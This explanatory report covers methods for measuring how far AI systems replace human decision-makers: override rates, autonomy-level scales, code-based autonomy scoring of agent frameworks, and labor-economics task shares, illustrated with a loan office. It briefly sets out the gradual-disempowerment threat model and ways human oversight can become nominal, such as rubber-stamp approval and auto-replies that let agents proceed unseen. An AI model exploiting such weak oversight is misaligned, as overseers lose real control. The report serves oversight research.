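# How to Measure How Far an AI System Replaces a Human Decision-Maker

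## The question and a worked example: one loan office

An AI system substitutes for a human decision-maker when it does work or makes decisions that a person otherwise would have. Substitution comes in degrees. In business lending, for example, AI tools now score borrowers and draft loan memos before the request reaches a banker, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). Measuring substitution means putting a number or a grade on how much of the work or the deciding has moved from the person to the machine.

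Laws, company reports and safety policies often use a cruder distinction, between decisions made by a human and decisions made by an AI. Which side a case falls on depends on which step counts as the decision. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur draws on experience of building software in government, where legal advice forbids delegating decisions to AI. Benjosaur argues that checking that a human makes the final decision is not enough to apply such a rule, and gives the example of a public consultation. If AI sorts thousands of responses into themes and officials then choose a policy, the officials make the final decision, but the themes have already narrowed the range of policies that look reasonable. Sorting takes judgment, because more than one set of themes can be correct. A banker who reads a memo drafted by software is in much the same position as those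 officials.

The presence of a person also doesn't show how much that person decides. A person whom an organization places in an automated process is usually called a *human in the loop*. *Crediting Humans* (2025), a paper on consumer lending, lists several reasons for including one: to correct the system's recommendations, to help people use it, and to have someone who carries accountability and liability. Only the first requires the person to decide anything. How much a human decides varies from file to file in the credit offices where HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, conducted interviews. Risk analysts there make the final decision on applications that get a yellow signal, which means the automated system's recommendation is ambiguous.

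The yes-or-no question may still be reasonable for single tasks. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organization as a set of task weights that can move between a human and an AI agent. In its basic model, the cheapest arrangement moves all of a task's weight to the AI or none of it, unless the two cost the same. A mixture can be cheapest when costs are nonlinear or tasks interact. Even if each task is all-or-nothing, the office can end up partly automated because a loan file involves many tasks.

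### Who needs the number

Regulators need this measurement because their rules usually treat human and automated decisions differently, however the statute is worded. *The Mills Review*, written for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a shift in retail finance from "human-led, episodic" activity to continuous, delegated services.

Employers mostly count the hours AI saves. PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) reports that First Internet Bank of Indiana cut compliance reviews for one class of small-business loan from 8–10 hours to less than one. The bank estimates that AI agents free 24,300 staff hours a year across four compliance workflows, and its chief executive, David Becker, wants staff to use the time to do twice as much business. Staff had spent those hours checking files, so the hours saved don't show who decides on the loans.

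AI developers want to know how much freedom customers give their products. To find out, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analyzed millions of interactions in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) have a larger worry. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, they argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human labor and thought. As AI replaces both, that dependence weakens, and people could lose their influence without any sudden takeover. The paper calls for estimates of the degree of disempowerment. If each step is small, as the paper suggests it may be, a yes-or-no test would detect very little until late in the process.

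### Decisions, agents and subagents

A decision is a choice that settles what happens in a particular case, such as whether an applicant gets a loan, whereas a recommendation leaves that choice open.

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Anthropic defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) puts more weight on what happens before the action, defining an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons, plans and acts to achieve goals. Software that only prints "approve" or "deny" next to a name is not an agent under Anthropic's definition, but software that also requests bank statements, checks them and sends the letter is.

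An AI agent can work for another AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines a user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults a second agent with specialist knowledge. The chatbot is then both a tool of the person and a user of the specialist agent. An *orchestrator* is an AI agent that divides a job among other agents. A *subagent* is an AI agent that gets its instructions from another AI agent. At a lender, an orchestrator might give the income check to one subagent and the fraud check to another, then combine their results into a recommendation.

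### The loan office

A lender gets 1,000 loan applications, and its AI recommends approving 600 and denying 400. A loan officer records a first verdict on every file before seeing the AI's recommendation, then makes the final decision. The two agree on 800 files, and the officer keeps that answer. On the other 200, the officer adopts the AI's answer in 150 cases and keeps the first verdict in 50, changing 10 recommended approvals to denials and 40 recommended denials to approvals. The lender therefore approves 600 − 10 + 40 = 630 applications and denies 370. The officer spent 30 minutes on each file before the lender used the AI and now spends 3, so the human time for the whole batch falls from 500 hours to 50.

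The numbers are invented, but the arrangement resembles real ones. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a small-business lender whose officers base their decisions on an AI model's recommendations. The separate first verdict comes from laboratory experiments. In the loan-approval experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants saw eleven facts about an applicant, such as income and loan amount, and judged the applicant's creditworthiness before getting any help from the AI. Studies of human-AI decision-making often use this two-stage design.

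Several simple readings of the loan office are possible, and all of the arithmetic is correct:

| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Files on which a human has the last word | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% |
| AI recommendations that the officer reverses (the override rate) | 50 of 1,000 | 5% |
| Final decisions that match the AI's recommendation | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
| Final decisions that differ from the officer's first verdict | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
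| Human time that has gone | 450 of 500 hours | 90% |

The 5% override rate is consistent with two opposing accounts of the AI's role. A lender that wanted to play down that role could cite the first row, or even the override rate, arguing that little has changed because the officer and the software mostly judge credit the same way. But the officer's time has fallen by 90%. A critic could cite the same override rate as proof that the officer accepts nearly everything without scrutiny, although the officer had independently reached the AI's answer on 800 of the 950 matching files.

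### Unit, baseline and combining rule

A usable measure of substitution needs a unit to count, a baseline to compare with, and a rule for combining many cases into one figure.

The unit may be a task, a decision or an outcome, and two British surveys show how the choice of unit changes what a percentage means. In 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA asked firms how much autonomy their AI agents had, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of these, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. (The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can have several kinds.) In the regulators' previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial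 services* (2024), 2% of AI use cases involved fully autonomous decision-making, as The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reported. A bank with fifty AI systems, one of them fully autonomous, would count towards the 2% as a whole firm in the 2026 survey but as only one of its fifty use cases in the 2024 survey. The matching percentages therefore don't show that autonomy stayed the same over the two years.

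To count decisions, we have to settle where one ends and the next begins. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on AI in chemistry, proposes dividing the number of mandatory human gates, or points where a person must approve, by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow. The officer must sign every file, so if approve-or-deny is the only consequential decision, the ratio is 1,000 to 1,000, or 1. The software might also decide, with no human check, which documents to request and how stable the applicant's income is. If those choices count as consequential, there are 3,000 decisions and still 1,000 gates, so the ratio drops to one third even though the office is the same.

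*Atria Dawn* (2026) examines decisions in AI-assisted projects and separates who proposed an option from who selected it. For methods and parameters, the AI most often proposed and a human selected (55.4% of decisions), while the AI made the final choice in only 9.2%. For goals and scope, the AI's share of proposals was far lower, at 16.9%, but its share of final choices was about the same. Counting only final choices would therefore show almost the same degree of substitution in both kinds of decision. Benjosaur's point about the consultation is a reason to count proposals too, since whoever draws up the options limits the choice.

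Measuring outcomes is also difficult because a loan has more than one. LendingClub, an American lender, randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which lets a human review the algorithm's decision. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical observable credit profiles and finds that human verification led to significantly higher interest rates. These adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond the AI's own prediction. Counting only approvals would have missed this human contribution, because it was in the interest rate.

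A baseline is the situation without the AI, or without the human, used to measure substitution. Removing the AI would leave the officer's first verdicts in place and change 150 decisions, while removing the officer would leave the AI's recommendations in place and change 50. Both comparisons are valid, so a report that gives one figure should name the baseline it used. The first verdicts are also an imperfect substitute for the decisions officers made before the AI arrived. An officer with 3 minutes for a file may judge it differently from one with 30, so the figure of 150 may understate or overstate how much decisions have changed.

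Real lenders seldom change only the decision-maker. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides by Chen and colleagues, describes a lender where humans alone decided from 2016 to 2020, the AI alone decided from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers decided with AI recommendations after that. But the company brought its officers back to reach new kinds of clients and to respond to a government cap on interest. The applicants and the prices changed along with the decision-maker, so a simple comparison of the periods would mix the effects of all three. LendingClub's random selection avoids that problem.

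Human judgment is also noisy. Two officers may disagree about the same application without any AI involved, so a changed verdict on one application is weak evidence that the AI took anything over. Benjosaur suggests comparing the whole distribution of outcomes with and without AI. Even this comparison can miss a takeover, because the AI could make every judgment without changing the distribution.

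The override rate also depends on how cases are combined. The 5% rate gives each file the same weight and pools two very different rates. The officer reverses 10 of 600 recommended approvals, or 1.7%, and 40 of 400 recommended denials, or 10%. For an applicant whom the AI has recommended denying, only the 10% rate matters. Files can also be weighted by the amount requested. If that amount is four times as large in each of the 50 reversed files as in each of the others, the officer has reversed recommendations on about 17% of the money.

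The same choice arises when a measure combines several aspects of one system. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores decision authority as 0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves and 1 if the system decides. It also scores, from 0 to 1, how hard the system is for a human to override and how slowly failures come to light. The loan office might score 0.5 for authority, 0 for override because the officer can reverse anything, and 0.9 for detection because bad loans take months to show. The paper's preferred rule takes the largest score, 0.9, while the average is 0.47 and the product is 0. The paper defends the maximum for cases where any one weakness can let harm through unchecked. That is a sound reason in safety engineering, but it doesn't justify calling the office 90% automated, since the 0.9 measures only how slowly bad loans are detected.

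### What the AI can do, may do, does and changes

Many disputes about how far an AI system replaces a human arise because people confuse four things: what the system can do, what people allow it to do, what it actually does, and what difference it makes.

An AI system may be able to do a task without having permission to do it. Zheng and colleagues point to human organizations, where an employee may be fully capable of a task and still need approval before starting it. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing robots, treats capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its setting. A robot that can run a warehouse alone has no license to work as autonomously in a care home. Having a tool also doesn't give a system permission to use it. In an example from *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a research agent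 can construct a valid request to a stockbroker although its authorization forbids placing orders. Similarly, the loan software might be able to send approval letters itself, while the lender's rules let it only recommend. Conversely, Feng and colleagues observe that a fairly weak agent can work without supervision if its task is simple and well defined.

A system can do less than it is able or allowed to do. Anthropic measured how long its coding agent works before it stops, and found that the longest stretches nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across the release of new models. If ability alone had driven it, one would expect a jump at each release, so Anthropic infers that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Working time is a rough proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job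 sooner, but the inference depends only on the absence of jumps. People also leave permissions unused. The loan officer is allowed to reverse all 1,000 recommendations but reverses 50.

The difference an AI makes is the hardest of the four to observe, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. The final decision matches the loan software's recommendation on 950 of 1,000 files, but the software changes the officer's mind on 150. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, found the same gap in medical imaging, where measures of the AI's influence on decisions showed differences between specialties that agreement scores had missed. It is harder to decide how to weigh the 150 decisions the software changed against the 50 recommendations the officer rejected, and whether one can divide the outcome itself between officer and machine.

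The difference can also change while the software and the rules stay the same. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question the AI's recommendations instead of accepting them automatically.

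## Scales of autonomy levels

An autonomy level is a rank on an ordered scale of how far a system acts without a human. To assign one, a grader looks at how people have arranged the work: who chooses an action, who must approve it, and who takes over when something goes wrong. The grader picks the description on the scale that fits best. A system at level 4 leaves less to the human than one at level 3, but the scale doesn't measure how much less.

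*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. Level scales grade how independently the system performs that function. Grading requires a description of the system but no record of its decisions, so a lender could grade its loan software before the first application arrives, when it could not yet calculate an override rate.

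### From undersea vehicles to cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, includes a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the human makes and carries out every decision. The computer lists options at level 2, suggests one at level 3, and selects one at level 4, though the human is free to ignore it. At level 5 the computer carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 it informs the human in time to stop it. From level 7 the computer does the whole job, and the levels differ mainly in whether the human is told. At level 10 the computer informs the human only if it decides to.

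On this scale the loan software is at level 4 if the officer sends out the decision, and at level 5 if the software sends it once the officer has signed. The two cases are a full level apart, although sending a letter takes no judgment. The scale also cannot represent a system that does a great deal while a human keeps firm control, because each higher level takes some control away from the human. In 2000 Sheridan remarked with some concern that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

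In the same year, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed grading four functions separately: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. If the loan software chooses documents and assesses income unchecked, it ranks high on acquiring and analyzing information. It ranks in the middle on selecting an action, since the officer can reject its recommendation, and at the bottom on carrying out the action if the officer sends the letter. Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to help engineers decide which functions to automate and how far. They point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing them.

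Regulation of self-driving cars has typically used a single scale, J3016 from the Society of Automotive Engineers. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. Level 1 adds one assisting system and level 2 combines several, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 no driver has to step in under those conditions, and level 5 has no such conditions. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), the levels differ in how limited the car's surroundings are, who is responsible for the driving, and who takes over when the system can't continue. A car's level therefore applies only within the conditions its makers specify.

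### Levels for AI agents

Feng and colleagues rank an AI agent's autonomy on five levels, according to the role its user plays. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to operate without its user, and they argue that developers can choose this separately from what the agent can do. To illustrate, they describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and computer each time, and the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

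| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | User's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and code while the user does the research | Calls on the agent, or approves each action |
| L2 | Collaborator | Reads and summarizes reports while the user analyzes data | Can edit the agent's work or take it over |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking which areas to explore further | Can give feedback and request changes |
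| L4 | Approver | Picks its own sources and data, asking only for login details and sign-off | Approves or rejects consequential actions |
| L5 | Observer | Produces the whole report | Can read the logs and switch the agent off |

Since the user may itself be an AI agent, a subagent can rank low on this scale with no human involved.

Autonomy in this sense is separate from what Feng and colleagues call agency, which is an agent's capacity to carry out intended actions and depends on its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) gives each property its own five-level scale. It treats the need for human approval of an action as part of autonomy, and the ability to undo the action as part of agency. For example, a loan that the lender has paid out is equally hard to recall whether an officer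 or the software approved it.

To check a developer's claim about an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and if it reaches a target accuracy it ranks as L5. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who can approve or reject actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The agent's rank depends on the least user involvement it needed to get there. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability, because a weak agent would fail the first round and rank below L5 even if its developer lets it run unsupervised.

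Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving scale instead. Their levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as its principal (the person or people in charge) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. At A.1 it automates a single task, and at A.2 a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but relies on the principal for critical decisions. At A.4 it does every task in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. The levels mostly track the share of tasks that the system handles, whereas Feng and colleagues grade what is left for the user to do.

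Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each system separately on autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They put AlphaGo, the Go program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model that could use tools, at the same autonomy level, A.3. On efficacy, they give AlphaGo E.1, because it can affect only a game, and Claude E.3. The efficacy grade combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in. Loan software that only makes recommendations acts in what they call a mediated environment, where a human has to turn its output into a real effect. An agent with intermediate impact in such an environment gets E.3, the same grade as an agent with tightly limited impact in the physical world.

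Zheng and colleagues also use more than one scale, grading capability separately from permitted autonomy. The levels run from advisers and forecasting tools to agents that can act as managers or decision-makers.

### Scoring an agent from its code

Cihon and colleagues inspect an agent's orchestration code, the software that passes messages between a language model, its tools and its user. They wanted a method that could eventually cover many agents without the cost and risk of running them. Their pilot used AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents.

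The scorer rates each of five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern impact: what actions the agent can take, and how well its environment contains them. The other three concern oversight: how freely agents interact with one another, when they consult a human, and how well people can observe what the system does. For most attributes, the scorer looks for a particular setting, such as human_input_mode in AutoGen. ALWAYS, which makes the agent seek human input after every step, gets the lower score. TERMINATE, which makes the agent consult its user about when to stop, gets the middle score, and NEVER gets the higher score. For the environment, the scorer checks whether the agent's code runs inside a Docker container, which keeps it from directly altering the host machine.

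Three researchers scored ten applications. The table shows how many applications received each score after the researchers agreed on a result. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters that is 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
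| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Interaction between agents | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Seven of the ten applications never consult a human once they are running, at least in their main configuration. The sample is too small and selective to generalize from: half the applications were the most popular ones built on AutoGen, and Cihon and colleagues chose the rest for their significance. The pilot is more informative about the method. Overall agreement was substantial, at 0.64, but it was weakest on actions, the attribute closest to what an agent can do to the world. Developers can also add their own tools or bring in a second framework, so everything an application can do can't be determined from AutoGen's settings alone.

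Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, including those for human oversight, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines code to a container. If developers generally keep defaults, the people who write a framework influence the autonomy of many agents that others build with it.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check but object that it misses how user and agent interact, which their own levels describe. Cihon and colleagues list the same limitation. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click, and answer that it may depend on the actions involved. An approval requirement alone doesn't show which agent is more autonomous.

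### Where the scales disagree

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) collects four scales of autonomy, two of which are described above. The other two are a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which ranks systems by the role of the AI, and one from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, which ranks them by who authorizes actions. The OECD's levels have names instead of numbers, so the table lists them in order.

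| Rank | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One automated task | AI as tool | User as operator | AI recommends, human decides whether to act |
| 2 | A range of tasks | AI as consultant | User as collaborator | AI acts only if a human approves |
| 3 | Most tasks | AI as collaborator | User as consultant | AI acts unless a human stops it |
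| 4 | All tasks in some circumstances | AI as expert | User as approver | AI acts without human involvement |
| 5 | All tasks, no oversight | AI as agent | User as observer | |

The word "consultant" appears in two columns with nearly opposite meanings. In Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a human calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant, while the AI plans and does most of the work. If a company reports "consultant-level" AI without naming its scale, readers can't tell which meaning it intends.

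The loan office example shows how far apart one system's ranks can be. Suppose the software works through the files by itself and needs the officer only for the final decision. The officer is then an approver, so the software is at L4, the second-highest level on Feng and colleagues' scale. On the OECD's scale it has the lowest rank, because it only makes recommendations and a human decides whether to act on them. If the software also sent the letters after approval, it would move up one rank on the OECD's scale but stay at L4 on Feng and colleagues'. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale it is in between, at A.3, because it does most of the tasks but depends on the officer for the critical one.

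The L4 rating is debatable, because the description of L1 also covers an agent that suggests actions and waits for approval. But at L1 the user plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it, which the loan officer doesn't do. The arrangement ranks differently on the two scales because the OECD's rank depends on who authorizes the last step, while L4 reflects how little the officer steers the work leading up to it.

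The same change in an agent can raise its level on one scale and lower it on another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studies agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, and rates them L2 on Mirsky's six-level scale, which runs from L0 to L5. To reach L3, an agent has to recognize when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a human, which these agents couldn't do reliably. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent that learned to ask for help more often would tend to move down, because its user would be more involved.

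Converting one scale into another is risky for the same reason. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set its minimum autonomy level for including products at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate level, A.3, which it treated as corresponding to L2 on the user-role scale. But a system at A.3 does most tasks and asks for input on critical decisions, which is arguably closer to L3 or L4. That conversion would turn the loan software's A.3 into L2, two levels below what a direct reading gives.

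### Why ranks cannot be averaged

An ordinal scale ranks things without fixing the distances between them. The steps on the driving scale are unequal. Going from level 1 to level 2 adds another automated function for an engaged driver, while going from level 3 to level 4 removes the need for a driver to step in under the stated conditions. Nobody has shown that these steps add equal amounts of autonomy, and it isn't clear what unit would compare them.

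The numbers given to autonomy levels only mark their order, so a comparison of averages can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose one lender has three systems at L2, L2 and L5, and another has three at L3, L3 and L4. The averages are 3 and 3.33, so the second lender looks more automated. If the top level were numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels would stay the same, but the averages would become 4.67 and 3.33, and the first lender would look more automated.

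Some summaries do not change under this relabeling. Under either set of numbers, the median system is at L2 for the first lender and L3 for the second, and the first lender has one system at the top level while the second has none. A regulator can safely publish how many systems are at each level. It can also weight the counts, for instance by reporting the share of loan applications handled at each level.

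*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores seven dimensions of self-directed behavior from 0 to 5, once for periods when the system is working on a user's request and once for idle periods. It averages the seven scores within each kind of period but never combines the two averages, and it treats the full profile of scores as the meaningful output. This is sensible because systems with very different profiles can have the same average. A system that scores 5 on one dimension and 0 on the other six averages 0.71, as does a system that scores 1 on five dimensions and 0 on two.

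*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a simulated control task in which performance was significantly worse when human and computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the selection of options lowered the operators' workload and improved their awareness of the situation, but performance rose only slightly. These results show that the effects of automation shouldn't be expected to grow steadily from one level to the next, even if the levels are in the right order, since the order depends on who does what and not on how well it is done.

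### What a single label hides

Staufer and colleagues applied the user-role levels to 30 widely used agents and found that most span several levels. Chat assistants mostly ranged from L1 to L3, and browser agents from L4 to L5. ChatGPT Agent, a chat product that can operate websites, covered L2 to L4. Within one product, ordinary conversation might be at L1 and a long research task anywhere from L3 to L5. On business platforms, the software assists at L1 or L2 while an employee builds an agent, but the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by an incoming email or a database change. A single rank for the platform would depend on which stage the grader considered.

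Scoring attributes separately shows differences that a single rank would hide. In the AutoGen pilot, an application called GPT-Academic always consults its user, so it gets the lower autonomy score for human involvement. It gets the higher score on three other attributes because it can run arbitrary code, it has access to the internet and the local machine, and its agents can interact without a set limit.

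*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by assigning levels to a system in a particular situation. The level depends on the task, its context and how the participants work together. It is determined by four yes-or-no questions about authority: whether the system may carry out a task, break it into smaller ones, start new ones, and change who works with whom. Software that may only make suggestions is at AL1, one step above a passive tool, and software with all four kinds of authority is at AL4. The loan software would be at AL1 for the decision to approve or deny. If it also decides which checks to start and how to divide them, it is at AL3 for gathering evidence. Separate levels for each task are more informative than a single rank for the office, but they require grading every task.

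Even a detailed profile describes a system's design and leaves out what the human reviewer does. The loan software is at L4 whether the officer reverses 50 of 1,000 recommendations, reverses 400, or signs everything unread. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for L4. They add that L4 and L5 may differ little in practice. An agent that can earn money on its own once a user clicks to approve poses much the same risk as one that needs no click.

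Settings in code have the same weakness. AutoGen's ALWAYS option makes an agent ask for human input after each step, but if the developer has also given the agent an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay even if no human has seen or answered the request.

### What levels are good for

Autonomy levels can be assigned with little work. Staufer and colleagues graded their 30 agents from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without testing how the agents behaved. Their grades therefore depend on what developers choose to publish. The researchers contacted every company for corrections, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

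A grader can also assign a level before anyone uses the system. Measures based on actual decisions can only be taken once the system is in use, and by then a badly designed lending system may have turned down many applicants. Code inspection is most useful before launch, when it can reveal that an agent never consults a human. A missing approval step is strong evidence that nobody will review the agent's actions, but an approval step is only weak evidence of review.

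Rules need thresholds, and setting a threshold requires only that the levels be ranked in order. A regulator can ban lending systems above L4 without knowing how far L4 is from L5. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates that rely on such a ranking. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body with evidence that it behaves at a given level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the maximum level at which the agent may operate.

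Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, base safeguards partly on the user-role levels. An agent at L5 automatically goes into the high-risk tier, which requires the most rigorous controls. They also score twelve other features from 1 to 3, such as the sensitivity of the data and whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and average the scores. But a single 3 is enough to put the agent in the high tier, a highest score of 2 puts it in the middle tier, and the low tier requires a 1 on every feature. The average therefore never changes the tier, so the objection to averaging ranks doesn't apply. However, the tiers don't measure substitution. Loan files contain regulated data, which scores 3, so the loan office's software would be in the high tier even if it only fetched documents for the officer.

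When rules rely on autonomy levels, an organization can keep its level even as the human's role shrinks. Under Feng and colleagues' proposal, the developer would have to renew a certificate after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment. Cutting the officer's time per file from 30 minutes to 3 would change neither the tools nor the environment, so the certificate would stay valid.

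## Shares of tasks in labor economics

Labor economists measure how much of the work has passed from people to machines, which autonomy levels leave out. They divide an occupation or an economy into tasks and estimate the share that machines perform. Unlike a level, a share is a quantity, so 40% is twice 20%, and shares can be meaningfully averaged across occupations.

### The task model

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes production as a range of tasks, each done by either people or capital, meaning machines and software. Making a shirt, for example, takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. In the model, the tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N, and people's advantage over machines grows toward N. Machines can do every task up to a threshold, I, and only people can do the tasks above it. The paper assumes that firms save money by using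 machines wherever they can, so machines do every task up to I and people do the rest.

The line is one unit long, so the part above the threshold has length N − I. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, that length is also labor's share of income, the part of the value produced that goes to wages. The elasticity describes how strongly firms shift from one task to another when relative costs change. At 1, if the cost of a task rises slightly, a firm cuts its use of that task in proportion, so its spending on the task stays the same. Every task therefore takes a fixed, equal share of total spending, and people receive the shares for the tasks they do, which add up to N − I.

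Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.4. The tasks run from 0 to 1, and labor gets 1 − 0.4 = 60% of income. Automation that raises I to 0.5 lowers labor's share to 50%, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. If new tasks for people then raise N to 1.1, labor's share returns to 1.1 − 0.5 = 60%, which they call the reinstatement effect. The tasks now run from 0.1 to 1.1, so the new tasks have replaced the lowest ones, which machines did. This replacement only keeps the algebra simple, and little changes if the tasks run from 0 to N instead.

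Labor's share can fall without lowering total wages. Total wages equal the value produced times labor's share, so if the share falls from 60% to 50%, total wages stay the same if automation also raises the value produced by 20%.

When the elasticity isn't 1, prices matter too, and the formula for labor's share becomes:

labor's share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × (r / w)^(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity, and Γ is the share of tasks that people do, adjusted for differences in productivity. The wage w is divided by the productivity of labor, and the cost of capital r is divided by the productivity of capital. At σ = 1 the price term drops out and Γ equals N − I. If σ = 0.5 and Γ = 0.6, labor's share of income rises from 68% when w is twice r to 72% when w is three times r, although no task has passed from machines to people. Economists must therefore remove the effect of prices before they infer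 substitution from income shares. Acemoglu and Restrepo did this with US industry data and estimated that displacement was stronger, and reinstatement considerably weaker, in the three decades before 2019 than in the preceding decades.

New tasks have played a large part in employment growth. About half of the growth from 1980 to 2015 was in occupations whose job titles or tasks changed. Acemoglu and Restrepo credit computers with creating specialized roles such as analyst for loan applications. AI agents create new tasks as well. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that even the company's nontechnical employees would need half the working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which would appear in the model as a rise in N.

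N − I measures substitution on a meaningful scale, but only for an industry or an economy, because a single loan decision has no labor share. The model also assigns each task entirely to people or entirely to machines, so it can't represent a decision that a loan officer and software both contribute to.

### Exposure scores

To apply the idea to particular jobs, researchers need a list of tasks. Most use O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues had both human raters and GPT-4 rate these tasks for their exposure to large language models. According to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026), a task counted as exposed if access to a language model would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality.

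A common version of the score, called β, gives a task a score of 1 if a language model alone can double its speed, 0.5 if that would take additional software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which four score 1, two score 0.5 and four score 0, would have an exposure of 50%. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) cites the best-known result, that around 80% of US workers might see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% might see more than half affected.

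These percentages measure the share of tasks that AI could speed up, not the share of work it replaces. A task counts if AI could cut the time it takes in half, so an occupation could score 100% while its workers still put in half their former hours. The ratings are also based on the language models of early 2023, and they describe what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

Later studies compare the scores with actual use. Demirer and colleagues count 44% of O*NET tasks as exposed to AI, but only 13% as actually done with it. In its 2026 report on labor market impacts, Anthropic found a similar gap in computer and mathematical occupations, where β covered 94% of tasks and recorded use of Claude covered 33%. Authorizing drug refills was rated fully exposed but did not appear in the usage data. Anthropic attributes such gaps in general partly to legal limits and human verification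 steps.

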